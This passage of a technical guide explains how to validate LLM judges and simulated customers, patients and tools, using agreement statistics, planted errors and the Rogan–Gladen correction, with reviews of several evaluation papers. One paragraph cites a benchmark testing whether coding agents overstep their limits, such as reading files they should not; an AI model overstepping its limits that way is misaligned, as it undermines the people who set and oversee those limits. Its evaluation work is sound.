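1. Copy the customer's exact words.
2. Copy the line of the script or the earlier turn that best
   supports or contradicts them, with its number.
   If there is none, write "none".
3. Is the fact supported? Answer "yes", "no" or "undecidable".

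Treat the script as true, even if it seems unlikely.
Do not use turn 7 or later as support.
If the script doesn't mention a fact and no earlier turn
supports it, answer "no".
Answer "undecidable" only if part of the script or conversation
is missing or the script contradicts itself.
Ignore greetings, feelings and small talk.
```

If Dana has mixed up her orders, the judge's output might be:

```
{
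  "customer_words": "The kettle is order 5120",
  "evidence": "Script, line 2: The kettle is order 4471",
  "supported": "no"
}
```

The prompt refers to "a customer" and doesn't mention a simulator. It covers only one kind of error, so early disclosure and withheld facts would need their own prompts. The fixed output format lets a program count the verdicts. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, similarly uses rubric items that each test one thing and requires the judge to answer in a set structure.

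### One judge or several

Developers can also combine the verdicts of several judges, but the error rate depends on how they combine them. Suppose three judges each wrongly flag 5% of correct replies, and their mistakes are independent. If one flag is enough to count a reply as an error, the three together will wrongly flag 14% of correct replies. Requiring at least two flags lowers this to 0.7%, but it also misses any error that only one judge flags.

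In practice, judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By a standard formula for correlated measurements, ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. Choosing judges from different model families therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

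Using several judges can still help find difficult cases, because developers can send the replies the judges disagree about to a person. But this won't catch errors that all the judges miss for the same reason.

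## What agreement with human raters shows

Developers often publish a judge's agreement with human raters as a single percentage, such as 97.6%. A judge can score that high and still miss most of the simulator's errors.

### The counts behind the percentage

Suppose Dana and other simulated customers send 1,000 messages, or turns, 20 of which contain an error. The judge flags 8 of those 20, along with 12 correct turns. Suppose for now that the human raters label every turn correctly.

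| | Error | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Judge passes | 12 | 968 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from this two-by-two table:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement: share of turns that the judge and the raters label the same way | (8 + 968) / 1,000 | 97.6% |
| Sensitivity: share of real errors that the judge flags | 8 / 20 | 40% |
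| Specificity: share of correct turns that the judge passes | 968 / 980 | 98.8% |
| Precision: share of the judge's flags that are real errors | 8 / 20 | 40% |
| Flagged rate: share of all turns that the judge flags | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |

The flagged rate of 2% is correct only because the 12 false alarms happen to offset the 12 missed errors. A developer who discarded the flagged turns would still keep 60% of the errors and would lose 12 good turns.

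### Why rare errors produce high agreement

Since 98% of the turns are correct, a judge can agree with the raters on nearly all of them by passing nearly everything. If half the turns contained errors, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would agree with the raters only 69% of the time.

Cohen's kappa tries to allow for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, then:

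kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

To find Pe, imagine that the judge and the raters each flag as many turns as they really did, but pick them at random. Both flag 2% of turns here, so:

Pe = 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608

kappa = (0.976 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1, which uses the same formula with a different chance term. If π is the average of the shares that the two raters flag, then for yes-or-no labels:

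Pe = 2π(1 − π) = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392

AC1 = (0.976 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392) ≈ 0.975

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this chance term cannot exceed 0.5. It also shrinks toward 0 as errors become rarer, while kappa's chance term grows toward 1. The two measures therefore diverge when a simulator rarely makes mistakes, as developers hope it will.

Two other imaginary judges, reading the same 1,000 turns, show what each measure rewards:

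| Judge | Errors caught | Correct turns flagged | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 8 of 20 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.39 | 0.975 |
| Passes everything | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 | 0.980 |
| Catches everything, with more false alarms | 20 of 20 | 58 | 94.2% | 0.39 | 0.936 |

The judge that passes everything has the highest agreement and the highest AC1. It has the lowest kappa, but a judge that misses most errors has the same kappa as one that misses none. A developer who wants to screen out bad conversations would much prefer the judge that misses none, despite its 58 false alarms.

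Both coefficients also change with the share of errors in the sample. If half of the turns were errors, the first judge's AC1 would fall from 0.975 to 0.44, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. Its kappa would stay at 0.39, but only by coincidence. A judge with the same specificity that caught 90% of errors would have a kappa of 0.89 if half of the turns were errors and 0.71 if 2% were.

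*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) summarizes a dispute among statisticians over whether low kappas for rare categories are a flaw. Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every rating as a random guess. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the cases are nearly all alike. Their reply applies well to a simulator audit, because a sample with almost no errors provides very little evidence of whether the judge can recognize one.

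*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) makes the related point that "chance" agreement is calculated from an assumption about how raters would behave if they weren't really agreeing, and isn't observed directly. Kappa and AC1 use different assumptions, so AC1 measures something different from kappa and isn't a more accurate version of it.

It also makes the usual verbal labels misleading. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the scale by Landis and Koch, who called a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair" and one above 0.80 "almost perfect". They acknowledged that their cutoffs were arbitrary. On that scale, the judge in the example is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1.

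Whether a judge meets an agreement threshold can depend on the statistic used. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compares humanitarian situation reports written by models and by people. Its project plan required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't specify a statistic. All four judges met the threshold on percent agreement (79% to 91%), but only one also met it on kappa.

Kappa can be close to zero even when raters agree on most cases. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 on violations involving reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rarer kinds of violation. The researchers explain that when violations are this rare, a few disagreements are enough to push kappa below zero despite high percent agreement.

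That is correct, but the low kappa values are still a warning. Suppose a judge and a person each flag a different item out of 100. They agree on 98% of items and have an AC1 of 0.98, but their kappa is −0.01 because they flagged none of the same items. One or two cases are too few to prove that the judge can't recognize these violations, but they give no evidence that it can.

### When people disagree with each other

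Human raters make mistakes too, and their mistakes distort measured agreement more when the errors they are looking for are rare. Suppose a judge labels all 1,000 turns correctly, while a human rater finds all 20 errors but also marks 10 correct turns as errors. The rater is wrong about only 1% of turns, but measured against the rater's labels, the judge appears to miss a third of the errors, and its kappa is 0.80.

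People may also apply different standards. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed the second half of the user's last message from medical conversations to see whether AI systems would recognize that information was missing. Four judge models and two independent clinicians graded 50 of the replies without knowing which system wrote them. One clinician rated 52% of the replies suitably cautious and the other 70%, while the judge models' figures ranged from 66% to 84%.

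All four judges were more lenient than the first clinician, but the strictest judge was slightly stricter than the second. The clinicians differed as much as the most and least lenient judges did, so a developer could make a judge look better or worse by choosing which clinician to compare it with.

Agreement between human raters gives a baseline for a judge model's agreement with them. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether language models hold their position under attack, two human raters had a kappa of only 0.395 on 30 shared items. The judge's kappas with human raters on the same items were similar, at 0.405 to 0.469. The researchers conclude that ambiguous cases were the main problem, because most disagreements were about replies that partially gave in.

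That is plausible, but estimates from 30 items are rough, and a judge can match the people's level of agreement while making different mistakes. Because agreement between the two people was low, neither person's labels can be treated as the truth. For a simulator, the remedy may be to define errors more clearly, since no judge can agree with both raters if one counts Dana's invented sister as a hallucination and the other doesn't.

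### PayPal's near-zero hallucination rates

*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes Proxy State-Based Evaluation, a method PayPal uses to test shopping and payment agents without building a working database. Language models simulate the customer and the tools, and another model, the state tracker, records what the database would contain after each step. One judge then decides whether the agent achieved the customer's goal, and another decides whether the simulated tools or customer made anything up.

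The test set has 51 scripts, and the researchers ran each one 10 times. The judge found a tool hallucination in 1.33% of conversations and a customer hallucination in 0.67%.

To validate the judges, two domain experts reportedly labelled 50 randomly chosen conversations. Both experts and the judge gave the same answer in 94.7% of cases for each kind of hallucination, and in 82.7% for goal completion. According to the abstract, human–judge agreement is above 90%, which indicates "reliable automated evaluation". The 82.7% doesn't necessarily contradict that, because three-way agreement is harder to reach than agreement between the judge and one expert.

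Fifty conversations are far too few to validate hallucination rates this low. If the judge's rates are right, a sample of that size would contain an average of 0.67 conversations with a tool hallucination and 0.33 with a customer hallucination. It would have a 51% chance of containing no tool hallucination and a 71% chance of containing no customer hallucination, so a judge that passed every conversation might have scored just as well.

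The experts and the judge also disagreed 5.3% of the time, which is four times the tool hallucination rate the judge found and eight times the customer rate. The true rates could be several times higher than the published ones if the experts saw hallucinations that the judge missed, but the published rates could be right if one expert raised a few false alarms. Chuang and colleagues don't report who flagged what, so a reader can't tell which is the case.

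The agreement rates of 94.7% and 82.7% also can't be shares of 50 conversations, because each conversation would count for 2 percentage points. Both figures would fit a sample of 75, or an average over the three pairs of raters, which would give 150 comparisons for 50 conversations. In that case, all three raters agreed in only 92% of conversations on each kind of hallucination and in 74% on goal completion.

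Chuang and colleagues have better evidence that their judge responds to hallucinations. Tool hallucinations rose steadily as they randomly removed more of the system's facts from the scripts, and removing facts about the customer had the same effect on customer hallucinations. Replacing the state tracker with the weaker GPT-4o raised the tool hallucination rate from 1.33% to 3.61%. The customer hallucination rate was 1.87% for customers told to be confused and 2.75% for those told to be ambiguous, compared with 0.67% for the default customer, who states every requirement at the start.

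These results show that the judge doesn't pass everything, and they support the researchers' advice to write complete scripts. But they don't show what share of hallucinations the judge catches, since a judge that caught only 40% could produce the same pattern.

The researchers separately had three people check 50 updates by the state tracker. A majority of the raters judged 92% of the updates correct, and agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (the version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.86. This check is more informative because the raters found some errors, apparently four. The simulated tools read from the tracker's record, so an error rate of 8% per update is surprisingly high given that t 1.33% of conversations contained tool hallucinations. Either most of the tracker's mistakes did no harm or the judge rarely counted their effects as hallucinations.

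They also reran the benchmark with a judge from another company, which tests whether a judge favors models from its own family but not whether it misses hallucinations.

### Having people grade the simulator directly

People can also audit a simulator without a judge model. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents as general practitioners, with GPT-4o-mini playing the patients. Two senior physicians read 32 complete consultations, two from each of 16 agents, alongside the patient's medical record and assigned persona. For each agent, one patient had a standard persona and the other was disoriented, remembered their history poorly, or both.

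The physicians answered three yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Unit | Yes | Kappa between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the clinical information consistent with the record? | Patient turn | 96.9% | 0.98 |
| Could a real patient have said this? | Patient turn | 93.8% | 0.92 |
| Does the patient's behavior fit the persona? | Consultation | 87.5% | 0.81 |

These figures measure the simulator directly, so they don't leave out errors that a judge model failed to detect. The first question is about script fidelity and the second is about realism, and the researchers report the results separately. Including deliberately difficult patients also makes the audit harder to pass than one with only cooperative patients.

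It is unclear what the first two percentages count. All three equal whole numbers out of 32 (31, 30 and 28), which suggests that the researchers counted consultations throughout. But a kappa of 0.98 would be impossible with one failure in 32, because a single disagreement would lower it to 0.65 or less. If they counted consultations, the 95% confidence interval for factual errors runs from below 1% to about 16%.

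Chen and colleagues used a judge, GPT-5.4, to grade the agents' diagnoses and treatments. They compared its scores with physicians' scores on 200 outputs and found average kappas of 0.92 and 0.89. This is strong evidence that the judge can grade the doctor agents, because even the best agent got only 70% of its diagnoses right, so the judge had many wrong answers to recognize. It doesn't show whether a model could find errors by the simulated patients.

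In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) also had people check the simulator directly. They removed one necessary detail from an agent's task, such as a recipient or a date, and had GPT-4o-mini supply it when the agent asked. Three raters read 200 of the replies and judged more than 99% to be correct, with an AC1 of about 0.99.

The 99% figure is the useful one because, with at most a couple of errors in 200 replies, the true error rate is probably no higher than 3% or 4%. The AC1 adds little, since it would also be 0.99 if two raters each rejected a different one of the 200 replies. The simulator's task was unusually easy because its prompt contained the missing detail and it had to answer only one question. The raters checked whether the reply answered the question and gave that detail, which is narrower than checking a long conversation for anything invented.

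### Choosing an informative sample

To estimate a judge's sensitivity, developers need a sample with enough real errors. In the running example, the sensitivity estimate of 40% comes from only 20 errors, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 61%. With 100 errors, the interval would run from 31% to 50%. But if only 2% of turns contain errors, people would have to read about 5,000 random turns to find 100.

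It takes less work to choose more of the turns that are likely to contain errors. *Beyond Social Pressure* drew its 152 validation items from every model and every outcome, so the sample included both replies that held firm and replies that gave in. PayPal's team could have drawn conversations from the runs with missing facts or confused customers, where hallucinations were more common. They could also have measured the judge's precision by having the experts read every conversation it flagged, which would be about ten out of 510 at the published rates.

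To find errors the judge missed, people need to read some of the passed turns as well as the flagged ones, and adjust for having read a smaller share of them. Suppose they read all 20 flagged turns in the running example and 100 of the 980 passed turns, and find 8 errors in the first group and 1 in the second. One error in 100 passed turns suggests about 10 in all 980, so the judge caught an estimated 45% of all errors. Without the adjustment, the estimate would be 8 of 9, or 89%. Even the adjusted estimate is very uncertain, because there was a 27% chance of finding no errors in the 100 passed turns, and the judge would then have appeared to catch everything.

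The number of separate conversations matters too, because twenty turns in which Dana repeats the same wrong order number are closer to one test of the judge than to twenty. Afrasyab's 50 replies came from only 33 prompts, so the confidence intervals for the raters' agreement use prompts, not replies, as the independent units.

The sample should also come from the simulator that the judge will grade. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, one judge's kappa with human labels was 0.762 on reports written by professionals but only 0.470 on reports written by models. Developers who switch to a new simulator can't assume the old validation still applies.

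Developers should publish the counts, whatever sample they use. *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can write programs that find bugs in code, is a good example. Three people labelled the same 600 items without seeing the judge's labels, and the majority label was final. They disagreed on 57 items. The majority marked 332 items as positive and the judge marked 334. The two agreed on 556 of the 600 items, which gives a kappa of 0.85.

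These totals are enough to reconstruct the two-by-two table. The judge found 311 of the 332 positives (94%) and correctly rejected 245 of the 268 negatives (91%). It agreed with people 92.7% of the time, a lower rate than that of the judge that missed 12 of the 20 errors made by Dana and the other customers.

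## Testing the judge on cases with known answers

A good simulator makes few errors, so a random sample of its conversations contains few to test the judge on, and people may disagree about the errors they find. Developers can avoid both problems by testing the judge on cases where they know the right answer. They can plant errors in correct messages, ask the simulator questions that have only one acceptable reply, or run real code and compare its output with the simulator's.

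### Planted errors

To plant an error, developers take a message that people have confirmed to be correct and change one detail. The share of changed messages that the judge flags is its sensitivity to that kind of error. Some changes should be harder to spot than others, because a judge that notices an absurd date may still miss two swapped digits. In Dana's script, she bought the kettle three weeks ago under order number 4471, and the toaster is order 5120. Developers could plant these errors, from the most obvious to the most subtle:

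| Planted message | What the judge has to notice |
|---|---|
| "I bought the kettle in 1987" | The date is absurd |
| "The kettle is order 9036" | The number isn't in the script |
| "The kettle is order 5120" | The number belongs to the toaster |
| "The kettle is order 4417" | Two digits have changed places |
| "I've had the kettle for over a month" | Three weeks is less than a month |

The test also needs correct messages in the same loose style, such as "about three weeks back, 4471 I think". Otherwise, a judge that flags anything vague would score very well.

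The rest of the conversation shouldn't reveal the error. If Dana now says 4417 but the assistant then looks up 4471, the judge can notice the mismatch without consulting the script. The simplest solution is to end the conversation at the planted error.

Developers can also change the judge's copy of the script and leave the conversation as it is. If they change the kettle's order number to 4472, Dana's 4471 becomes a contradiction. If they delete the number, 4471 becomes an unsupported fact. A program can make such changes for thousands of conversations, and the messages keep the simulator's own wording.

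Developers should report the judge's results separately for each level of difficulty, because a single total would depend on how many easy errors they included. They also need enough cases at each level. A judge that catches all 30 errors at one level could still miss up to about 10% of such errors in general.

### Altered diagnoses in a patient simulator

In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) planted errors to test both a judge and the people they compared it with. Their simulator, GPT-4.1, plays patients with depression who answer questions from an AI system that helps choose an antidepressant. Each patient's script contains about eight medical facts. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, labels each medical concept the patient mentions as accurate, inaccurate or unsupported by the script.

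The judge labelled 96.6% of the 8,210 concepts accurate, 1.1% inaccurate and 2.3% unsupported. A nurse and a psychology graduate also labelled 1,786 concepts from 100 conversations. The judge's kappa with their agreed labels was 0.78, and their kappa with each other was 0.73.

Raters could reach high agreement by labelling everything accurate, so the researchers altered 292 of those 1,786 concepts, replacing hypertension with prehypertension, for example, or diabetes with prediabetes. For each concept, a program searched medical vocabularies for the 20 most similar terms and chose one that wasn't a broader or narrower version of the original. The simulator then put the altered concept into the patient's own words, which could blur the difference further, since a patient who mentions "my blood pressure thing" might mean either hypertension or prehypertension.

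On the altered concepts, the judge agreed with people at a kappa of only 0.24, and the two people agreed with each other at 0.30. Shawon and colleagues conclude that people and the judge both struggle to catch subtle substitutions, so similar errors could go unnoticed in real use.

The low kappas make the judge sound worse than it was. Nearly all the altered concepts should get the same label, "inaccurate", and kappa tends to be low when one label dominates. The F1 scores for each label are more informative. To calculate F1, the researchers divide the number of items to which both raters gave a label by the average number to which each rater gave it. For the judge and the people, F1 was 0.87 for "inaccurate" and 0.37 for "accurate". These scores imply that, of the 292 altered concepts:

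- both labelled about 211 inaccurate
- both labelled about 18 accurate
- they disagreed about the other 63

If every alteration produced a real error, the judge caught between 72% and 94% of them, depending on how many of the 63 it labelled inaccurate. By the same reasoning, the two people caught about 79% on average.

The overall kappa of 0.78 is also hard to interpret, because the planted errors contributed to it. They make up 16% of the sample, whereas the judge found errors in only 3.4% of concepts in the main set of conversations. The 0.78 therefore doesn't show how well the judge and people would agree on ordinary conversations, which have far fewer obvious errors.

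### From planted errors to natural ones

The judge did much worse on errors that the simulator made by itself. People found 109 of these unsupported statements, mostly passing mentions of medicines such as Tylenol or of minor symptoms such as headaches. The judge flagged 76 statements, with an F1 of 0.58 against the people's labels. That implies an overlap of about 54, so the judge caught about half of the errors that people found and flagged about 22 statements that they hadn't. The people's labels are imperfect too, since their F1 with each other was 0.75.

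The kind of error probably explains much of the gap. When the researchers replaced one diagnosis with another, the judge could compare the new diagnosis with the one in the script. But to flag a patient's mention of taking ibuprofen, the judge had to detect that the script contained nothing about it. The judge may also accept such a remark because a real patient might say it.

Developers can partly correct for this by measuring sensitivity separately for each kind of error and weighting the results by how often each kind occurs naturally. Suppose a judge catches 90% of contradictions but only 50% of invented additions. A test with only planted contradictions would put its sensitivity at 90%. If 80% of the simulator's real errors are additions, the judge will catch only 58% of them:

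0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

This correction requires some natural errors to show which kinds are common. In the patient study, the judge labelled as unsupported 10.0% of the concepts mentioned by distracted patients, compared with 0.4% for cooperative patients with the same health literacy. Distracted patients are therefore a good place to start looking for natural errors.

Planted errors can also be harder to detect than natural ones. Shawon and colleagues deliberately chose substitutions that were easy to mistake for the original. A simulator that usually makes cruder mistakes would be easier to check. A judge's sensitivity to planted errors is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on its sensitivity to natural ones.

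### Questions with one right answer

A probe is a question to the simulator whose correct reply the developers decide in advance. For example, they could remove the purchase date from Dana's script and have the assistant ask when she bought the kettle. She should say that she isn't sure, and any date she gives is made up. The replies show how often the simulator invents details when asked for ones missing from its script. Developers can also use the replies to test the judge, because it is easy to tell which ones it should flag.

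Each probe that removes a fact from the script needs a matching probe that keeps it. A simulator that always outputs "I'm not sure" would pass every probe with a missing fact but fail when the assistant asked for something Dana knows.

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used probes to check a simulated client who consults an AI lawyer. The benchmark draws on 432 real Chinese civil judgments. The AI lawyer reads a consultation that omits important facts, asks the client for more information and predicts how the court ruled on each claim. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash plays the client and is instructed to answer from the facts of the case, withhold unrelated details and express uncertainty if the facts don't cover the question.

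An answer invented by the simulated client could easily spoil this test, because the researchers compare the AI lawyer's prediction with the real court's decision. Suppose the court dismissed a claim for repayment because the plaintiff had no proof of the loan. If the simulated client invents a signed receipt, an AI lawyer that correctly predicts success on those facts will lose points.

Legal experts wrote probes to test whether the client answers accurately, avoids revealing too much and keeps to the facts it has. Removing a fact and then asking about it directly tests the last requirement, since the client should say that it doesn't know.

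Zhang and colleagues also report that legal experts agreed with their judge, DeepSeek-R1, on 92.7% of decisions. This figure doesn't measure the client's performance, because the judge grades the AI lawyers. As part of that grading, it decides whether a lawyer's question is relevant and whether the facts of the case can answer it. The researchers also used the probes to check whether the client gives adequate, factual replies to questions that the judge accepts. If it doesn't, an AI lawyer could get credit for a good question but receive no useful information in reply.

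### Comparing a simulator with real code

If a simulated tool also exists as working code, developers can run the code and compare its output with the simulator's. This check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it is available only where developers could have used the real tool. For tools that have no code, they have to assume the simulator will do as well as it does with existing ones.

In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) had language models invent thousands of tools in fields from financial trading to customer support. The tools exist only as written specifications, and a language model simulates their responses. To check the simulator, the researchers compared it with the code of ACEBench, an existing test of tool use. The simulator matched the code in 151 of 161 cases (94%, with a 95% confidence interval of 89% to 97%).

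The simulator seems to have done worse on the invented tools, where a judge model accepted 86% of its responses as fitting the specification. The simulator handled 95.9% of badly formed calls correctly, though it leaves most of that task to ordinary code. It was right on only 83.6% of calls that broke one of the tool's documented rules and 82.5% of fully valid calls.

The paper's results by tool suggest an accuracy above 86%. With eight to ten calls per tool, 57% of tools had no incorrect responses, 32% had one, 7% had two and 3% had three. That works out to about 94% correct, so the two figures can't describe the same set of responses.

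The simulator invented an error in response to a valid call in 58.3% of its mistakes, and let an invalid call succeed in only 10.0%. Castellani and colleagues trace many of the mistakes on valid calls to incomplete specifications. If a specification doesn't describe what a tool should return in some situation, the simulator has to make something up, and the judge has no firm basis for grading the response.

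### A judge with "0% false positives"

The 86% figure is reliable only if the judge is, so Castellani and colleagues tested the judge on 698 responses. They checked 200 of these by hand and used a program to check whether the other 498 were correct. The judge was right about 680, or 97%, with what the researchers call a "0% false positive rate".

The researchers don't define "positive", but the 0% false positive rate makes more sense if a positive is a response that the judge accepts. A false positive is then a wrong response that it accepts, and a rate of 0% means that it caught every error. Many readers would take a false positive to be a correct response that the judge rejected. But the researchers describe nine of the judge's 18 mistakes as overly strict, which sounds like rejecting correct responses, and the rate would then be above 0%.

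This reading also fits the judge's purpose. If the judge rejects a correct response, the system tries again, but if it accepts a wrong one, the error enters the training data. The other reading is still possible if the researchers don't count strictness as a mistake. In that case, the judge's other nine mistakes must all be errors it missed. A two-by-two table would have shown which reading is right.

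Under either reading, the judge did far better than one that accepts everything. The researchers generated the 200 hand-checked responses from three kinds of wrong response and three kinds of correct response, with two or three examples of each wrong kind for every example of each correct kind. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the responses were therefore wrong, so a judge that accepted them all would have scored only 25% to 33%. The judge classified 197 of the 200 correctly, or 98.5%.

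The judge's score on all 698 responses is less impressive, because a larger share of the other 498 were probably correct. If the simulator was right on 86% to 94% of those, a judge that accepted everything would have scored between 68% and 77% overall, still well below the actual judge's 97%.

The results may be somewhat optimistic, however. The researchers refined the judge on handmade examples until it reliably detected each type of error, then tested it on errors of the same general types. A type they didn't think of would be missing from both the examples and the test.

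### Right replies and wrong records

Even a perfect judge can miss a serious error if it sees the simulator's replies but not its records. A simulated returns tool might reply with "Return created for order 4471" but record the return under order 5120. The reply would look correct, and nobody would notice the error until someone looked up the order.

*EnvSimBench* measures how often this happens. Each of its 400 cases gives a language model the stored state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's code. The model predicts the tool's visible reply and every change to the stored state. A program then compares both predictions with the result of running the code.

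In 200 medium cases, the call changes three to six stored values. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted exactly the right reply in 76.5% of these cases but the right state in 8.5%. The best of the seven models got the state right in 17.5%. In a larger set with 100 cases for each number of changes, DeepSeek got every reply right and every state wrong when the call changed three values.

One call checks a one-time password and changes five values. Six of the seven models gave the same reply as the real tool, but none got all five values right. Three of the six apparently failed to mark the user as verified, so a later step that depended on the user's status could fail for no visible reason.

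Showing the judge the stored state might not help much. To know what the state should be, the judge would have to work out what the code does, which the seven models failed to do. Running the code is a far more reliable way to find the correct state.

Exact matching makes the simulators look worse than they are, though. The password check records the current time, which no model can know without running the code. Qwen3.5-397B identified all five values that should change but failed because its time was 34 seconds off. Values that only exist once the code runs appeared in 24% of DeepSeek's failures on calls with three or more changes.

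Those cases can't explain most of the gap. Even if DeepSeek had passed all of them, it would have got the state right in only about 30% of calls with three or more changes, compared with 66% for the reply. The models often made real errors by leaving out side effects, such as creating a log entry.

Exact matching can also reject replies that have the right meaning. On calls that should fail, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always got the state right, but only 15% of its replies matched. For example, it would write "Security not found" where the code returned the same message with a label marking the call as failed. A judge model could recognize that the two mean the same thing, so it makes sense to have a judge check the wording and a program check the state.

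The overall scores need a baseline too. The highest score for the state across all 400 cases was 42.3%, but a simulator that never changed anything would score 25%, because nothing should change in 100 of the cases. When the state should have changed, the best model was right in 23.0% of cases.

Letting the models reason before answering made little difference to the best results. On calls that change the state, accuracy ranged from 19.0% to 24.7% with reasoning and from 10.0% to 23.0% without it. DeepSeek improved the most, from 10.0% to 19.0%. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies rose from 72.7% to 86.3%, but the accuracy of its states rose only from 22.7% to 24.0%, so its errors became harder to detect from the replies.

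As with the hidden fields in JFTA-Bench, developers need to check both what the simulator shows the agent and what it records.

### Simulators that models write as programs

A language model can also write a simulator as an ordinary program, which then runs without the model. Developers often test such a program by giving it past inputs and checking whether it reproduces the recorded outcomes. This provides known answers only for situations that have already occurred.

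*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated loan office where every applicant in the records took exactly one day to complete a form. One program ignored the recorded times and assumed one day for everybody, so it reproduced history perfectly. When asked what would happen if an applicant finished the form in one second, it still allowed a full day.

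The researchers had language models write 86 such programs for loan applications, a pharmacy, manufacturing and computer operations. They asked the programs what-if questions, such as when a case would finish if a worker were absent, and got the correct answers from separate, carefully checked simulators. They then compared several ways to decide which of the programs' answers to trust.

Their own method, Vouch, first checks that the program reproduces history. It then changes an input and checks whether the output responds as the rules require. In the loan office, it might add an hour to another applicant's form. If that applicant's results don't change, the program isn't using the time. If anything that happened before the form is different, the program has another fault. Vouch doesn't need the correct answer to the original question.

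The 62 programs written by Claude models gave 277 wrong answers. The history check alone accepted 207 of them, while Vouch accepted 5. But Vouch also rejected 430 of 6,075 correct answers.

Language models did worse as judges. Each judge accepted the same number of answers as Vouch, starting with those it was most confident in, so that rejecting more answers couldn't make a judge appear safer. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text.

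| Judge | Answers in the comparison | Wrong answers among those the judge accepted | Wrong answers among those Vouch accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reading the program and the answer | 2,028 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reading only the program | 6,352 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, able to run the program | 679 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Jev, reading the program and the answer | 2,028 | 2.3% | 0.2% |

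Letting Haiku run the program helped less than one might expect, partly because it did so for only 41.8% of the answers and judged the rest from reading alone. Developers who give a judge a way to test something should therefore check that the judge uses it, or require it to.

A stronger judge might do as well as Vouch. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read 101 programs and answers and accepted no wrong answers. But the samples for the stronger judges contained at most four wrong answers, so the judges had few chances to accept one. A random sample of a good simulator's conversations has the same weakness.

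Almost all of Vouch's advantage over the history check came from only one of the three systems used to generate the programs. The researchers wrote Vouch's tests by hand for particular kinds of change, so it could miss faults outside those kinds. When they added a worker to the simulated offices, every program failed the history check and Vouch accepted none of them, although about half of the programs' answers were right. Claude models helped write the reference simulators, so the references and the Claude-written programs could contain the same mistake, which the scores wouldn't reveal.

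The same approach can directly test a language model that simulates a shop. Suppose the script allows returns within 30 days, and the simulator accepts Dana's kettle after three weeks. It may be following the script or just doing what shops usually do. To find out, developers can change the limit to 14 days and run the conversation again. A simulator that follows its script will now refuse the return. Developers can then test the judge by giving it the original conversation with the new script. The judge should flag the shop for accepting the kettle.

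## From flagged replies to a hallucination rate

The share of replies that a judge flags usually differs from the simulator's real error rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out errors the judge missed. Developers who know the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct for both. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026).

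### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A flagged reply is either a real error that the judge caught or a correct reply that it wrongly flagged. The flagged rate is the sum of the two:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, the judge flagged 2% of the turns, caught 40% of the errors and passed 98.8% of the correct turns:

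(0.02 + 0.988 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.988 − 1) = 0.008 / 0.388 ≈ 0.02

The corrected rate is also 2%, because this judge's false alarms happen to offset its missed errors. The same judge would be wrong about most other simulators:

| True error rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 5.1% |

The judge makes good simulators look worse than they are and bad ones look better. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the point where the bias changes direction, which is 2% for this judge. (They treat a correct reply as the "positive" result, so their "sensitivity" is what this section calls specificity.)

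Differences between simulators also look smaller in the flagged rate than they are. When the true rate rises by one percentage point, the flagged rate rises by only 0.39 points, which is the denominator of the correction. A developer who halved a simulator's errors from 2% to 1% would see the flagged rate fall only from 2.0% to 1.6%, and might conclude that the work had barely helped.

### Why low rates are fragile

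When errors are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. Suppose a judge flags 2% of replies and has a sensitivity of 60%:

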